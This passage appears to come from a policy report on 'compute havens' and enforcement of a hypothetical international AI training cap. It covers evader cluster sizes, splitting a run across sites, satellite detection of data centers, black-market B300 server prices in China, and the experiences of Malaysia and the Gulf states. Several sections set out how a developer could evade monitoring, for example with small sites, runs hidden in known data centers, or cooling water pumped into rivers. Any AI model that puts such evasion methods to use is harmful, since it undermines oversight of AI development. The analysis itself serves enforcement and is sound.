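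The size of cluster an evader needs therefore depends mostly on the cap. An evader could exceed a cap of 10²⁶ in seven weeks with a 50 MW site, which nearly every country in the previous table could power. Even with computing power equal to 5,000 H100s, an evader could exceed it in 19 months. With the newest chips, that much computing power draws about 4 MW, which the Cayman Islands could supply. To exceed a cap near 10²⁹, an evader would need several gigawatts and much better chips than today's.

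A developer that spends a year on one training run will be well behind its competitors by the end, because the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch. Late in 2025, Epoch projected that the largest run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s, which would need about 2 GW of servers at Colossus 2's efficiency. A 1 GW haven would be too small to match that run at the same speed. But if an agreement held everyone else under a cap, a slow run could still produce the world's most capable model, and the delay would matter much less to the evader.

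### Splitting a run across several sites

A developer could also divide a 1 GW cluster into five sites of 200 MW. Putting all five in one country would not reduce the total electricity needed, but each site would be small enough to run on gas generated power on site, and a breakdown at one would disturb the grid less. Putting them in five different countries would allow countries with smaller power systems to host one. A 200 MW load is 6 percent of Paraguay's average demand and 9 percent of Iceland's.

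The difficulty is communication between sites. In the simplest method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their changes after every step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, every exchange involves 2 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, each site needs a connection of about 1.6 terabits a second, far more than an ordinary commercial line provides. If the sites combine their changes only once every 500 steps, each needs 3.2 gigabits a second, which is easy to rent. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need extra computation to get an equally good model.

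There is little evidence on how well training across several sites works at the largest scale. Epoch's best guess in late 2025 was that companies would keep training in single data centers for the next two years, although it thought this "far from clear". Its main reason was that American data centers were growing fast enough to make splitting unnecessary. It also noted that connecting several sites adds points of failure but makes it easier to use scattered spare power. A developer evading the rules could not use a single large site, so it might accept an inefficient method that a lawful company would reject.

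Splitting a run across five countries also requires five governments to cooperate. If one withdrew, the run would lose a fifth of its computing power, and an informer in any of the five could expose the whole operation. Splitting the run also doesn't reduce the number of chips that must be imported, and obtaining them remains the hardest part for any haven.

### What satellites can see

A gigawatt site is hard to hide because its chips produce so much heat that large cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where it shows up in satellite images. Epoch counts and measures the chillers and cooling towers to estimate a site's power, then checks the result against permits and company statements. A haven would probably publish neither, so estimates there would be rougher, but the site would still be visible.

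Sites of 50–200 MW are visible too. Epoch's database includes some under 50 MW, and its Malaysian entries show that the method works outside the United States. A site of a few megawatts would be much harder to distinguish from an ordinary data center or factory. A developer could also avoid some of the telltale cooling equipment by pumping hot water into a river, which American law restricts.

Satellites reveal much less about what happens inside. Epoch notes that outsiders often don't know for sure who is using a running data center's computing power. A government that openly refuses inspections may care little about being seen. A host that has signed an agreement and wants to cheat has more reason to use small sites or to hide a forbidden training run in a large, known data center.

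## How much more do buyers pay when they are shut out of the compliant market?

The price premium is how much more a shut-out buyer pays than the compliant market charges for the same chips or chip-hours. It depends heavily on whether the buyer wants to own the chips or rent them. In April 2026, buyers in China paid about twice the American price for a server with eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most advanced chips. By early December, sellers were asking more than five times the American price. The gap in rents is much smaller. The highest rent reported in April works out to about $4.80 per chip-hour, probably no more than Americans were paying.

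### The price of a restricted server

Industry sources told Reuters that a B300 server cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 and 7 million in April, according to The Standard. By mid-year, traders were giving the Financial Times prices of more than 8 million (Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, gives prices of over 15 million yuan in September and over 17 million on October 10.

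Later reports give prices in dollars. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a price of $2.8 million in early November, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) gives prices of up to $3.4 million later that month. The most recent figure is $3 million, from *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026).

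The table converts yuan at 6.8 to the dollar up to midyear and 6.7 after that, roughly the rates these reports use. It compares each price with an American price of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 from April.

| Date | Price in China | In dollars | Multiple of US price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $0.6 million | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1.0 million | 1.9 |
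| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan | $1.2 million | 2.1 |
| September | over 15 million yuan | $2.2 million | 4.1 |
| October 10 | over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | 4.6 |
| Early November | – | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| Late November | – | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 |
| Early December | – | $3.0 million | 5.5 |

The American price is uncertain. Reuters gives $550,000, while the Financial Times gives nearly $400,000 for the DGX B300. The two figures may describe different machines, since DGX is Nvidia's own brand and other manufacturers also build servers around the B300. They may also come from different dates. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised prices early in 2026 by far more than their component costs had risen, so $400,000 could be an old list price. Neither outlet explains its figure, so these explanations are guesses. The higher figure seems the better one to use, because two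 of Reuters' sources gave it and 财经杂志 was still using it in October. The choice matters because 8 million yuan is 2.1 times $550,000 but 2.9 times $400,000.

All of these are asking prices, and the recent ones are weak evidence of what buyers pay. 财经杂志 followed a middleman who spent almost two months trying to broker B300 sales and completed none. By early December, resellers in Shenzhen had no B300s left and were steering buyers toward older chips, according to 方. The shortage still looks real, because the older chips have become more expensive too. Servers with the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by mid-2026.

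### What restricted chips rent for

Reuters also reported rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month for a B300 server on a one-year contract. The server's eight chips provide 5,840 chip-hours in an average month of 730 hours, so the highest rent equals 32.5 yuan, or about $4.80, per chip-hour.

There is no published American rate for the same contract in the same month. The closest substitute is an index from Liquid Compute, a New York startup, cited in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). It put the B300 at $4.55 an hour in November 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026, with a steady rise in between. A straight line between those points gives a little under $6 for mid-April, and the highest reported Chinese rent was about a fifth below that estimate. Because one-year contracts tend to be cheaper per hour than short rentals and the index may include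 both, it is safer to conclude only that the April figures show no sign of a rental premium.

Later evidence points to a small premium. A Financial Times survey around midyear found that Chinese rents matched or exceeded American rents. In mid-November the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centers, and B300 rents inside China rose by almost 10 percent in the following weeks. Liquid Compute's index fell 7 percent between late October and November 24, to $7.19. If Chinese and American rents were equal in October, these changes would produce a premium of about 18 percent.

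That is smaller than the differences between American quotes. In the same week as Liquid Compute's $7.19, EconoTimes put the B300 at $10.85. The cloud company Nebius raised its price for renting one without a long contract to $9.50 in October (钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*). Estimating a precise rental premium would require detailed knowledge of the contracts being compared.

### Why Chinese rents were once lower

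Banned chips once rented for less in China than in the United States, which the Financial Times attributes to a plentiful supply of smuggled chips. Rent depends on how many chips a market already has and how many customers want them, while the cost of a new server matters only to someone deciding whether to add one. Once the chips were in China, their owners had few other places to use them, so they presumably had to accept what local customers would pay.

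Then supply shrank and demand grew. US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March, and Taiwan and Malaysia opened their own investigations. Chinese customs blocked the H200 chips that Washington had approved for export. Three of the largest Chinese model developers reported that in February and March their models processed up to six or seven times as much text as in December.

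Even so, rents lagged far behind purchase prices. At 190,000 yuan a month, a server takes 37 months to earn back a price of 7 million yuan, or 21 months to earn back 4 million, before electricity and repairs. Owners who had bought early could profit at a rent that would lose a new buyer money. As long as Chinese companies could lawfully rent abroad, owners in China could not charge much more than foreign data centers did.

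### The markup per chip-hour

To compare the purchase markup with rents, one can spread it over the time the server is in use:

extra cost per chip-hour = (price in China − US price) ÷ (8 chips × hours in service)

| Date | Markup per server | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April 2026 | $0.48 million | $2.30 | $1.40 |
| October 10 | $1.99 million | $9.50 | $5.70 |
| Early December | $2.45 million | $11.70 | $7.00 |

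The calculation assumes that the chips are always in use, and it leaves out interest. If customers use the chips 70 percent of the time, as in the Carnegie model, each figure rises by about 43 percent. A buyer who borrowed December's extra $2.45 million at 10 percent would pay another $3.50 per chip-hour in the first year.

A three-year life is the more cautious assumption for a restricted server, because Nvidia won't repair it and a policy change could suddenly erase the markup. President Trump has said the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips, which include the B300, in two or three years, once a newer generation is available. But the A100 is six years old and still gaining value in China. An April buyer who resold in October would have paid no premium and would have made more than a million dollars, if the October quotes were real.

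The prices quoted in December are hard to justify by rental income alone. Even at $10 per chip-hour, with every chip always busy, a $3 million server takes more than four years to pay for itself. Buyers at that price must expect rents to keep rising or badly want machines that a rental provider can't take away, or perhaps very few are buying.

On the Carnegie model's assumptions, a 1 GW compute haven rents out about 2.4 billion chip-hours a year, so each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $2.4 billion in revenue. But the site would need about 49,000 eight-chip servers, and prices for single servers may be a poor guide to a purchase that large. The Supermicro case, as described in The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026), involved an alleged $2.5 billion of equipment, which would be about 4,500 servers at $550,000 each. Nobody has tried to buy ten times that many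 in a restricted market, and the attempt would surely push prices up.

### What sets the premium

Enforcement is the clearest cause. Prices had risen slowly since the start of 2026, then rose sharply after smuggling investigations reduced supply, according to Reuters' sources. In early November, Nvidia told data-center customers abroad to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). The American rule on remote access followed on November 16, and the highest quotes rose from $2.8 million to $3.4 million that month.

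The same rule seems to have lowered rents elsewhere. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that Asian data centers tried to rent their spare capacity to American customers, and that sellers began offering thousands of B300s intended for data centers with Chinese customers. A restriction can therefore widen the premium by making chips scarcer for the buyers it shuts out and more plentiful for everyone else. This effect is limited, since new B300 orders still take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. Enforcement also doesn't explain the whole premium, because the biggest increase came between midyear and October, when demand was also growing quickly.

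Legal sales of weaker chips ought to limit the premium. A buyer who can get several licensed H200s for the price of one smuggled B300 has less reason to buy the B300. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule made such licenses possible, but capped shipments of each product to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Stronger chips still face a presumption of denial. The permitted sales hadn't started by April because the two governments disagreed about the conditions, and the uncertainty apparently pushed the B300's price up further.

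Chinese chips are the other alternative. In July, a server with eight of Huawei's 910B chips rented for 13,500 to 22,000 yuan a month, according to SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026). That is 7 to 12 percent of the top B300 rent in April. The 910B is older and does much less work per hour, so it isn't necessarily better value, but it can run many jobs. Huawei's newer 950PR is a closer rival, though its production is still limited and its software lags well behind Nvidia's. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips. If Huawei and others can fill those orders, the premium should shrink.

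Buyers pay some of the premium to get a server immediately. On September 8, one supplier was offering B300 servers for 10.3 million yuan each with delivery in four to eight weeks, while servers available on the spot cost over 15 million that month. The difference is about $700,000, more than a whole server costs in the United States. Part of it reflects doubt about whether the later delivery would happen. 财经杂志 gives the example of a seller who promises a server for 7 million yuan before the spot price passes 13 million. The seller can break the contract, pay a 30 percent penalty, sell to someone else and still come out 3 or 4 million yuan ahead.

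Sellers who expect to lose some shipments charge more for the rest. If a seller pays $550,000 for each server and a fifth of them never arrive, the others have to sell for about $690,000 to cover the cost. To account for the whole markup, losses would have to reach 47 percent at April's price and 82 percent at a price of $3 million. Losses that high seem implausible for a business that attracts so many people, so most of the markup is probably profit from scarcity.

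Buyers should pay less for a machine that might be confiscated and that the manufacturer won't service. Many large Chinese companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware because they fear American sanctions. They prefer to rent it, which leaves the risk with the owner.

### Who receives the premium

Nvidia and the server makers get roughly the ordinary price, because they make the first sale in the compliant market. The markup goes to whoever owns the server after that. According to 财经杂志, trading companies outside mainland China make most of the profit, while individual middlemen make very little. The middleman who closed no deals had hoped for a commission of about $5,000 a server, around 0.2 percent of the spot price.

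Early owners have gained as well. In 2025, one group of investors built a data center in Guizhou, in southwestern China, and filled it with Nvidia machines, including 64 B300 servers. A large internet company rents all of it. If the investors paid 4 million yuan for each B300 server, the 64 servers had risen in value by about 830 million yuan ($124 million) on paper by October.

Owners can also profit in the compliant market. A B300 cost a cloud company about $2.26 an hour to own and run in July, according to SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M2.5/M2.7 · 每美元性能*, and the chip rented for at least $7.19 an hour in November. That leaves about $5 an hour for the owner. An operator who only runs other people's servers would earn a fee, which competition would keep low.

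The host country gets the least. A host that sells only power and land makes about $0.2 billion a year from a 1 GW site, or around 9 cents per rented chip-hour. Spread over a server's three-year life, April's markup was 25 times that, and the host would get none of it unless it taxed the chips or owned some of them.

This division depends on which input is hardest to replace. Suppose a customer will pay $15 per chip-hour, running the chips costs $1, and five countries have a suitable site, but only one trader has the chips. A country that asks for $3 loses the trader to one that asks for $2, and the bidding continues until the host gets little more than it spends on electricity. The trader keeps nearly all of the $14 left after running costs. If chips were plentiful and only one country allowed the training run, that country could keep most of the $14.

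Data-center hosts in Southeast Asia are closer to the first case. Nvidia has temporarily stopped shipments to its partners there, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, and a finished building with a grid connection earns nothing without chips. A compute haven would have somewhat more bargaining power because permission for a forbidden run would also be scarce. How the haven and the chip owner split the premium would depend on how many other havens there were and how many chips were outside the controls.

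### Would someone evading an AI agreement pay more?

Unlike Chinese companies today, a developer under a ban on large training runs would have no lawful alternative. It might also be an American laboratory with more money to spend than Chinese companies have. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that Chinese companies will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI in 2026, and that China's buildout is only 15–20 percent the size of America's.

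An evader might also expect a larger return. SemiAnalysis argues that AI tools already return five to ten times their cost, so chip rents could rise a lot before customers stopped paying. A company with the only model above the legal limit could presumably charge even more.

The developer would also need a large, tightly connected cluster. Elon Musk says such clusters are getting more expensive while smaller ones get cheaper, and in December he put the dividing line at about 5,000 chips, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026). If Musk is right, prices for individual servers in Shenzhen understate what an evader would pay.

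The premium might also be lower. Chinese companies openly sell the output of restricted chips at home and abroad, but a model from a forbidden training run might be illegal to use in every country that had joined the agreement, and most paying customers would probably be in those countries. A developer that couldn't sell its product couldn't pay much of a premium, unless a government or a very rich backer funded it for reasons other than profit.

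An agreement could also leave lawful owners with large clusters they could no longer use for their original purpose. Most could use them to answer users' queries instead, so the chips would keep much of their value. But some owners might sell cheaply, and an evader that could buy from them would pay less than a Chinese buyer does now.

An evader might also have little time to use the hardware. If it expected the authorities to shut the cluster down after a year, it would have to recover the markup in that year, and April's markup would come to about $6.80 per chip-hour instead of $2.30. That would limit what a careful buyer offered for the hardware. It would also make renting more attractive, because the owner would bear the risk, though it would charge for doing so.

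A ban would probably produce a larger premium than the one Chinese buyers paid in April, if the developer evading it could sell its model somewhere or didn't need to. An agreement that only required disclosure and audits would probably produce almost no premium. A training run using 100,000 chips for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours, so a premium of $2.30 per chip-hour would cost the developer about $550 million. Some developers would pay that to escape a ban, but they would have less reason to pay it to avoid an audit.

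## What has Southeast Asia gained from renting compute to restricted buyers?

Malaysia is the best-documented case of a country renting AI compute to buyers who could not import the chips themselves. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that approved data-center investment in the country grew from RM1.25 billion in 2021 to RM95.8 billion (about $24 billion) in the first half of 2026. People in the industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 GW of capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia probably kept only a small part of what those customers paid. When tougher American controls began to look likely in November 2026, lenders stalled about half of the financing deals for new projects.

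### What US law allows

Remote access means using chips in another country over the internet. The customer sends its code and data to a data center abroad and downloads the finished model. The chips never enter the customer's country, so controls on shipping them don't necessarily apply.

In July 2026, the law firm Freshfields advised in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* that data centers could still generally sell computing power to customers who would need a license for the chips, though Americans who helped them might need their own license. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would add about 60 percent to the advanced computing power it can use.

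The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The bill would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the explicit power over remote access that it lacked, according to a statement from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), a sponsor. The Senate's version covers rented machines but not managed platforms, on which a customer can also train a model. The Senate had not voted by late July, and in November lawmakers were trying to put several export-control measures into the annual defense bill, according to Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*.

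The administration acted without waiting for Congress. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which BIS issued. The rule relies on BIS's existing control over the chips, presumably because of doubts about the agency's power to regulate rental itself.

| Arrangement in Malaysia | Before November 19, 2026 | Since then |
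|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned company imports advanced chips | License needed | License needed |
| A Malaysian company imports chips and rents them to a Chinese company | Generally no license | License needed for the import, and for serving the customer above the threshold |
| An American company imports chips for its own use | Generally no license | No license if the exporter files reports |
| Anyone sends the chips on to China | License needed | License needed |

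Some companies thought the license requirement for Chinese-owned importers had lapsed in 2025, when Washington stopped enforcing a related rule. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, that the requirement still applied, but did not tell existing data centers to stop using their chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

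Sending chips on to China without a license is illegal diversion, which is a separate matter from renting them out in Malaysia.

### How Johor became a data-center hub

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019 because they were using too much of its limited land and electricity. From 2022 it allowed only small amounts of efficient new capacity. Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait, had more land and electricity and could serve the same customers. Approved investment of all kinds in Johor rose from RM48.5 billion in 2024 to RM91.1 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to Invest Johor's *Johor-Singapore SEZ’s RM68 Billion Fuels State’s Record Investment Haul*.

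Chinese operators came to Malaysia early. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* in January 2025, the technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich described a large Nvidia cluster at a site owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL, across the street from a data center owned by the Chinese company GDS. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in the same discussion that Malaysia had been adding around 3 GW of capacity over a few years, much of it for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. That figure must have included sites under construction, since the industry estimates current capacity at only 1.4 GW.

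Official figures are far higher. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said in November that Malaysia's 117 data centers have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). That is slightly more than the whole country's average electricity use, so most of it can't be running. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (Malaysiakini, 2026) calls the 117 "approved" projects, which makes more sense.

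The investment figures also suggest that much of the data-center capacity has not been built yet. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Spread over 23,500 MW, that is about $4 million per megawatt. Construction in China costs about $6 million per megawatt, excluding chips.

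### What Malaysia earned

Malaysia's investment authority projected that data centers would contribute RM14.1 billion (about $3.6 billion) to the economy in 2025, according to TechNode Global. If half of that came from Chinese customers, they accounted for $1.8 billion. But such figures usually include profits that foreign owners can take out of the country. A host that sold only power and land for 700 MW of servers would make about $150 million a year, on the same assumptions as for a 1 GW site. Malaysia's actual gain from Chinese demand was probably between $150 million and $1.8 billion, and higher where local companies such as YTL owned the buildings.

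Only part of this came from customers avoiding chip controls. Some Malaysian data centers run social media and online shopping services, which the new rule does not restrict if they need AI chips only for recommendations.

The boom has created few jobs for its size. BusinessToday's *Malaysia’s Approved Investment Up 11% To RM218 Billion, 99,030 Jobs Created* (2026) reports that the government expects 34,475 jobs from RM149.6 billion of service-sector investment approved in the first half of the year. Data centers and cloud computing made up 64 percent of that investment. Even if all those jobs were in data centers, that would be RM2.8 million of data-center investment per job, compared with about RM1.1 million per job for approved projects outside services.

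Tax revenue is harder to estimate. Malaysia has offered data-center investors tax allowances based on their capital spending, so new sites probably pay little tax at first. One drawback is electricity use, since 1.4 GW of data centers running at full capacity would use about 6 percent as much electricity as the country does now. Water has been a more local problem, and in late 2025 Johor officials said they had stopped approving the data-center designs that used the most water.

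### Chinese tenants in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan

Chinese companies dominate Southeast Asia's market for rented AI compute, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026). Individual contracts rarely become public. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) recounts a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data center in Johor, Malaysia.

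The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for around $100 million and installed them in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. A month later, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using much of a 15,000-chip Blackwell site in Osaka. The site's Japanese operator, Datasection, had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion.

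The Osaka deal is a useful comparison because few people consider Japan a lax jurisdiction. Chinese companies seem to have gone wherever they could find chips and a building to house them, including a close American ally. The November rule's limits on serving large Chinese customers also apply in Japan.

In all three countries the chips stayed where the operators had installed them. This is harder to establish for Speedmatrix, because the United States and Singapore are investigating its parent, the Singapore company Megaspeed, over alleged diversion of chips to China. Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said in November that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. Evidence of the alleged diversion wouldn't be evidence of the reported rental to Alibaba, or vice versa.

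### How Malaysia responded to American pressure

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips. It introduced the rule after allegations of smuggling. The rule doesn't cover renting the chips out, because rented chips stay in Malaysia. Malaysia still doesn't require a license to import the chips, and data centers don't have to tell the government who their end users are. These are roughly the rules a government would choose if it wanted to stop smuggling but keep its Chinese tenants.

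The government moved much faster in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive had just resigned over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Washington was preparing new controls.

| Date in 2026 | What the Malaysian government did |
|---|---|
| November 10 | Said Speedmatrix was not under investigation |
| November 12 | Said it was considering a law to monitor data centers and their chips |
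| November 13 | Said it had not cleared Speedmatrix, and that it was checking whether chips had left the country |
| November 18 | Told data centers to comply with the new US rule |
| November 24 | Moved to stop operators from serving Megaspeed and six related companies, which the US had just blacklisted |
| December 1 | Asked the US for the names of companies importing Nvidia chips |

On November 10 Johari said there was no "credible evidence" and no formal foreign request. Two weeks later his ministry was directing that operators not host the company, lease it space or provide it with services. Malaysia is still only considering the monitoring law described in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), which would go further than any of the other steps.

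Malaysia may not be able to enforce much yet. Johari told parliament that officials were struggling because they had no proper records of who buys the chips, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia is partly responsible for this obstacle, since it could require data centers to name their customers.

Anwar has said Malaysia will accept a condition that chips American companies make there go only to the United States, but won't agree to bar Chinese or other foreign companies from making chips there for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He was talking about chip factories, so it's unclear how hard Malaysia would push Chinese tenants out of its data centers.

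### What the hosts were afraid of losing

The most immediate worry was losing access to chips. A banker told Teoh that without them a data center "can't even offer any compute", and that no lender would finance a company under American investigation. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened to impose import restrictions and stricter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status in its export-control system.

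Malaysia had a lot of other business at stake. The United States was its largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion, and Google alone has a $15 billion project there. China and Singapore each invested around RM38 billion. These investments help explain why Anwar gave way to Washington on American companies but still refused to shut out Chinese ones.

Local owners came under pressure before the rule was published. YTL Power, which owns YTL's data centers, lost an eighth of its market value in the week of November 10 as investors tried to work out its exposure to Megaspeed. The loss of RM5.5 billion, about $1.3 billion, is roughly nine times the $150 million a year that Malaysia might earn by selling power and land to Chinese-serving data centers. Share prices can recover, though, and the loss fell on YTL's shareholders rather than the Malaysian treasury.

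The damage to future projects could be larger. A former manager of a Malaysian data-center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity customers had signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built. But the boom may already have been fading. Data-center approvals came to RM27.7 billion in the third quarter (the nine-month total of RM123.5 billion minus the first-half figure), well below the average of RM48 billion in each of the previous two quarters. Large projects make quarterly figures volatile, but The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) also notes that the industry already faced questions about financing and returns.

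Singapore has less room for data centers and probably worries more about its reputation as a trading center. It says it has been working with Washington but received "limited information or assistance" from American officials in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Indonesia and Thailand have smaller industries and presumably fear losing the chips they need to expand most of all. Under the new rule, the easiest way for any of these countries to keep getting chips is to host American companies.

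### Was Malaysia a compute haven?

Until November 2026, Malaysia was closer to a permissive state, because the rentals were generally lawful and broke no agreement. American companies built under the same loose rules as Chinese ones, and there is no sign that the government charged Chinese tenants extra for getting around the chip controls.

Malaysia moved to cut off particular companies almost immediately after the United States named them, which a haven would have tried to avoid. The best argument that Malaysia was a haven is that it chose not to ask who was using the chips, even though people in the industry knew much of the demand was Chinese. That looks like willful ignorance, but it is weak evidence because asking would have revealed mostly lawful business.

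Demand from restricted buyers arrived fairly slowly. China lost direct access to advanced chips in October 2022, and four years later Malaysia had about 700 MW serving the Chinese market, some of which would have come even without the restrictions. Bitcoin miners doubled Kazakhstan's share of world mining within months of China's mining ban, but their machines needed little more than a shed and a power line. If evaders of an AI agreement moved as slowly as Chinese demand moved to Malaysia, other governments would have years to notice a large haven forming.

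New investment stopped much faster, because lenders and chip suppliers could pull back within days. The same pressure would probably work on any host that has lawful investment to protect and still needs foreign loans and more chips. It would work less well on a host that had already paid for its chips and had only forbidden tenants. Even Malaysia has so far given up mostly future business, because the licensing deadline for existing Chinese customers is not until mid-February.

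## What did the Gulf states receive for accepting security conditions?

In July 2026, the United States let approved buyers in the UAE import advanced chips without a license, after the UAE had spent about three years accepting American conditions on who could use the chips. By contrast, the United States tightened licensing for Malaysia that November.

In return for accepting conditions, the Gulf states got permission to buy the best chips at the ordinary price, along with a plan for a very large AI campus with American tenants. They have been slow to turn that permission into working data centers. By July 2026 the Emirati AI company G42 had received only a first batch of chips, and in December the first 200 MW of the campus was just entering testing.

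| Date | What the American side did | What the Gulf side accepted or promised |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Required licenses for chip sales | – |
| April 2024 | Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 | G42 to give up Chinese suppliers |
| May 2025 | Backed a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi | Customer checks, an end to AI ties with China, investment in the United States |
| November 2025 | Approved up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain | Security and reporting requirements |
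| July 2026 | Dropped licenses for approved buyers in the UAE | G42 to become a US company by April 2027 |

### From license requirements to a 5 GW campus

In October 2023 the United States began requiring export licenses for advanced AI chips sent to the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and much of the rest of the Middle East, partly because it feared the chips would end up in Chinese hands. Companies could still sell the chips with a license, but officials could attach conditions or leave an application unanswered.

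G42 needed American chips for its data centers, but it also used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei and had invested in Chinese technology firms. Late in 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would phase out Chinese hardware. The following April, Microsoft bought a $1.5 billion stake in G42 and took a seat on its board. Microsoft's total commitment to the UAE is now $15.2 billion, including a 200 MW data-center expansion, according to Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026).

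Even after G42's promise, the State Department was still hinting in 2025 at concerns about sending the company sensitive technology, perhaps because of its reported ties to Huawei, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

The plan for a 5 GW campus, announced in May 2025, came with stricter terms. The two governments would strengthen customer identity checks, and the U.S. Department of Commerce said the computing power was reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1*. In the first phase, Stargate UAE, G42 would pay for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle would run the site (IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for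 Stargate UAE* (2025)).

The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). These terms are demanding for a host country because the UAE would pay for the buildings, let another government restrict its choice of tenants, and help finance competing sites abroad.

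The UAE's largest promise was to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States across 30 planned projects, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon* (2026). That is more than twice the country's annual economic output. But the sum shouldn't be counted as payment for chips, because the investments are supposed to earn a return and Emirati funds would probably have put some of the money into American assets anyway.

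In September 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI were discussing space on the campus, but none had yet signed, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

### The first 35,000 chips

The Commerce Department was also slow to grant licenses, approving the first large sales in November 2025, two years after the license requirement began. It allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. According to Just Security, the department reportedly approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to deliver on its investment pledges.

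This was far less than either company wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced plans for 600,000 over three years. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) estimates that 1 GW of compute needs about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would supply about 70 MW, or 1.4 percent of the planned campus. Just Security gives a higher figure of 100 MW.

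Washington gave the buyers permission to purchase the chips, which they paid for themselves. At the late-2025 American price of roughly $500,000 for an eight-chip server, 35,000 chips would have cost about $2.2 billion.

The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish. The Middle East Institute memo urged the department to publish them, partly so that companies could invest with more certainty. According to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*, G42 says it will run the chips under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that follows Commerce Department guidelines. Outsiders can't tell how strict the system is without seeing the license terms.

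### What the July 2026 rule allows

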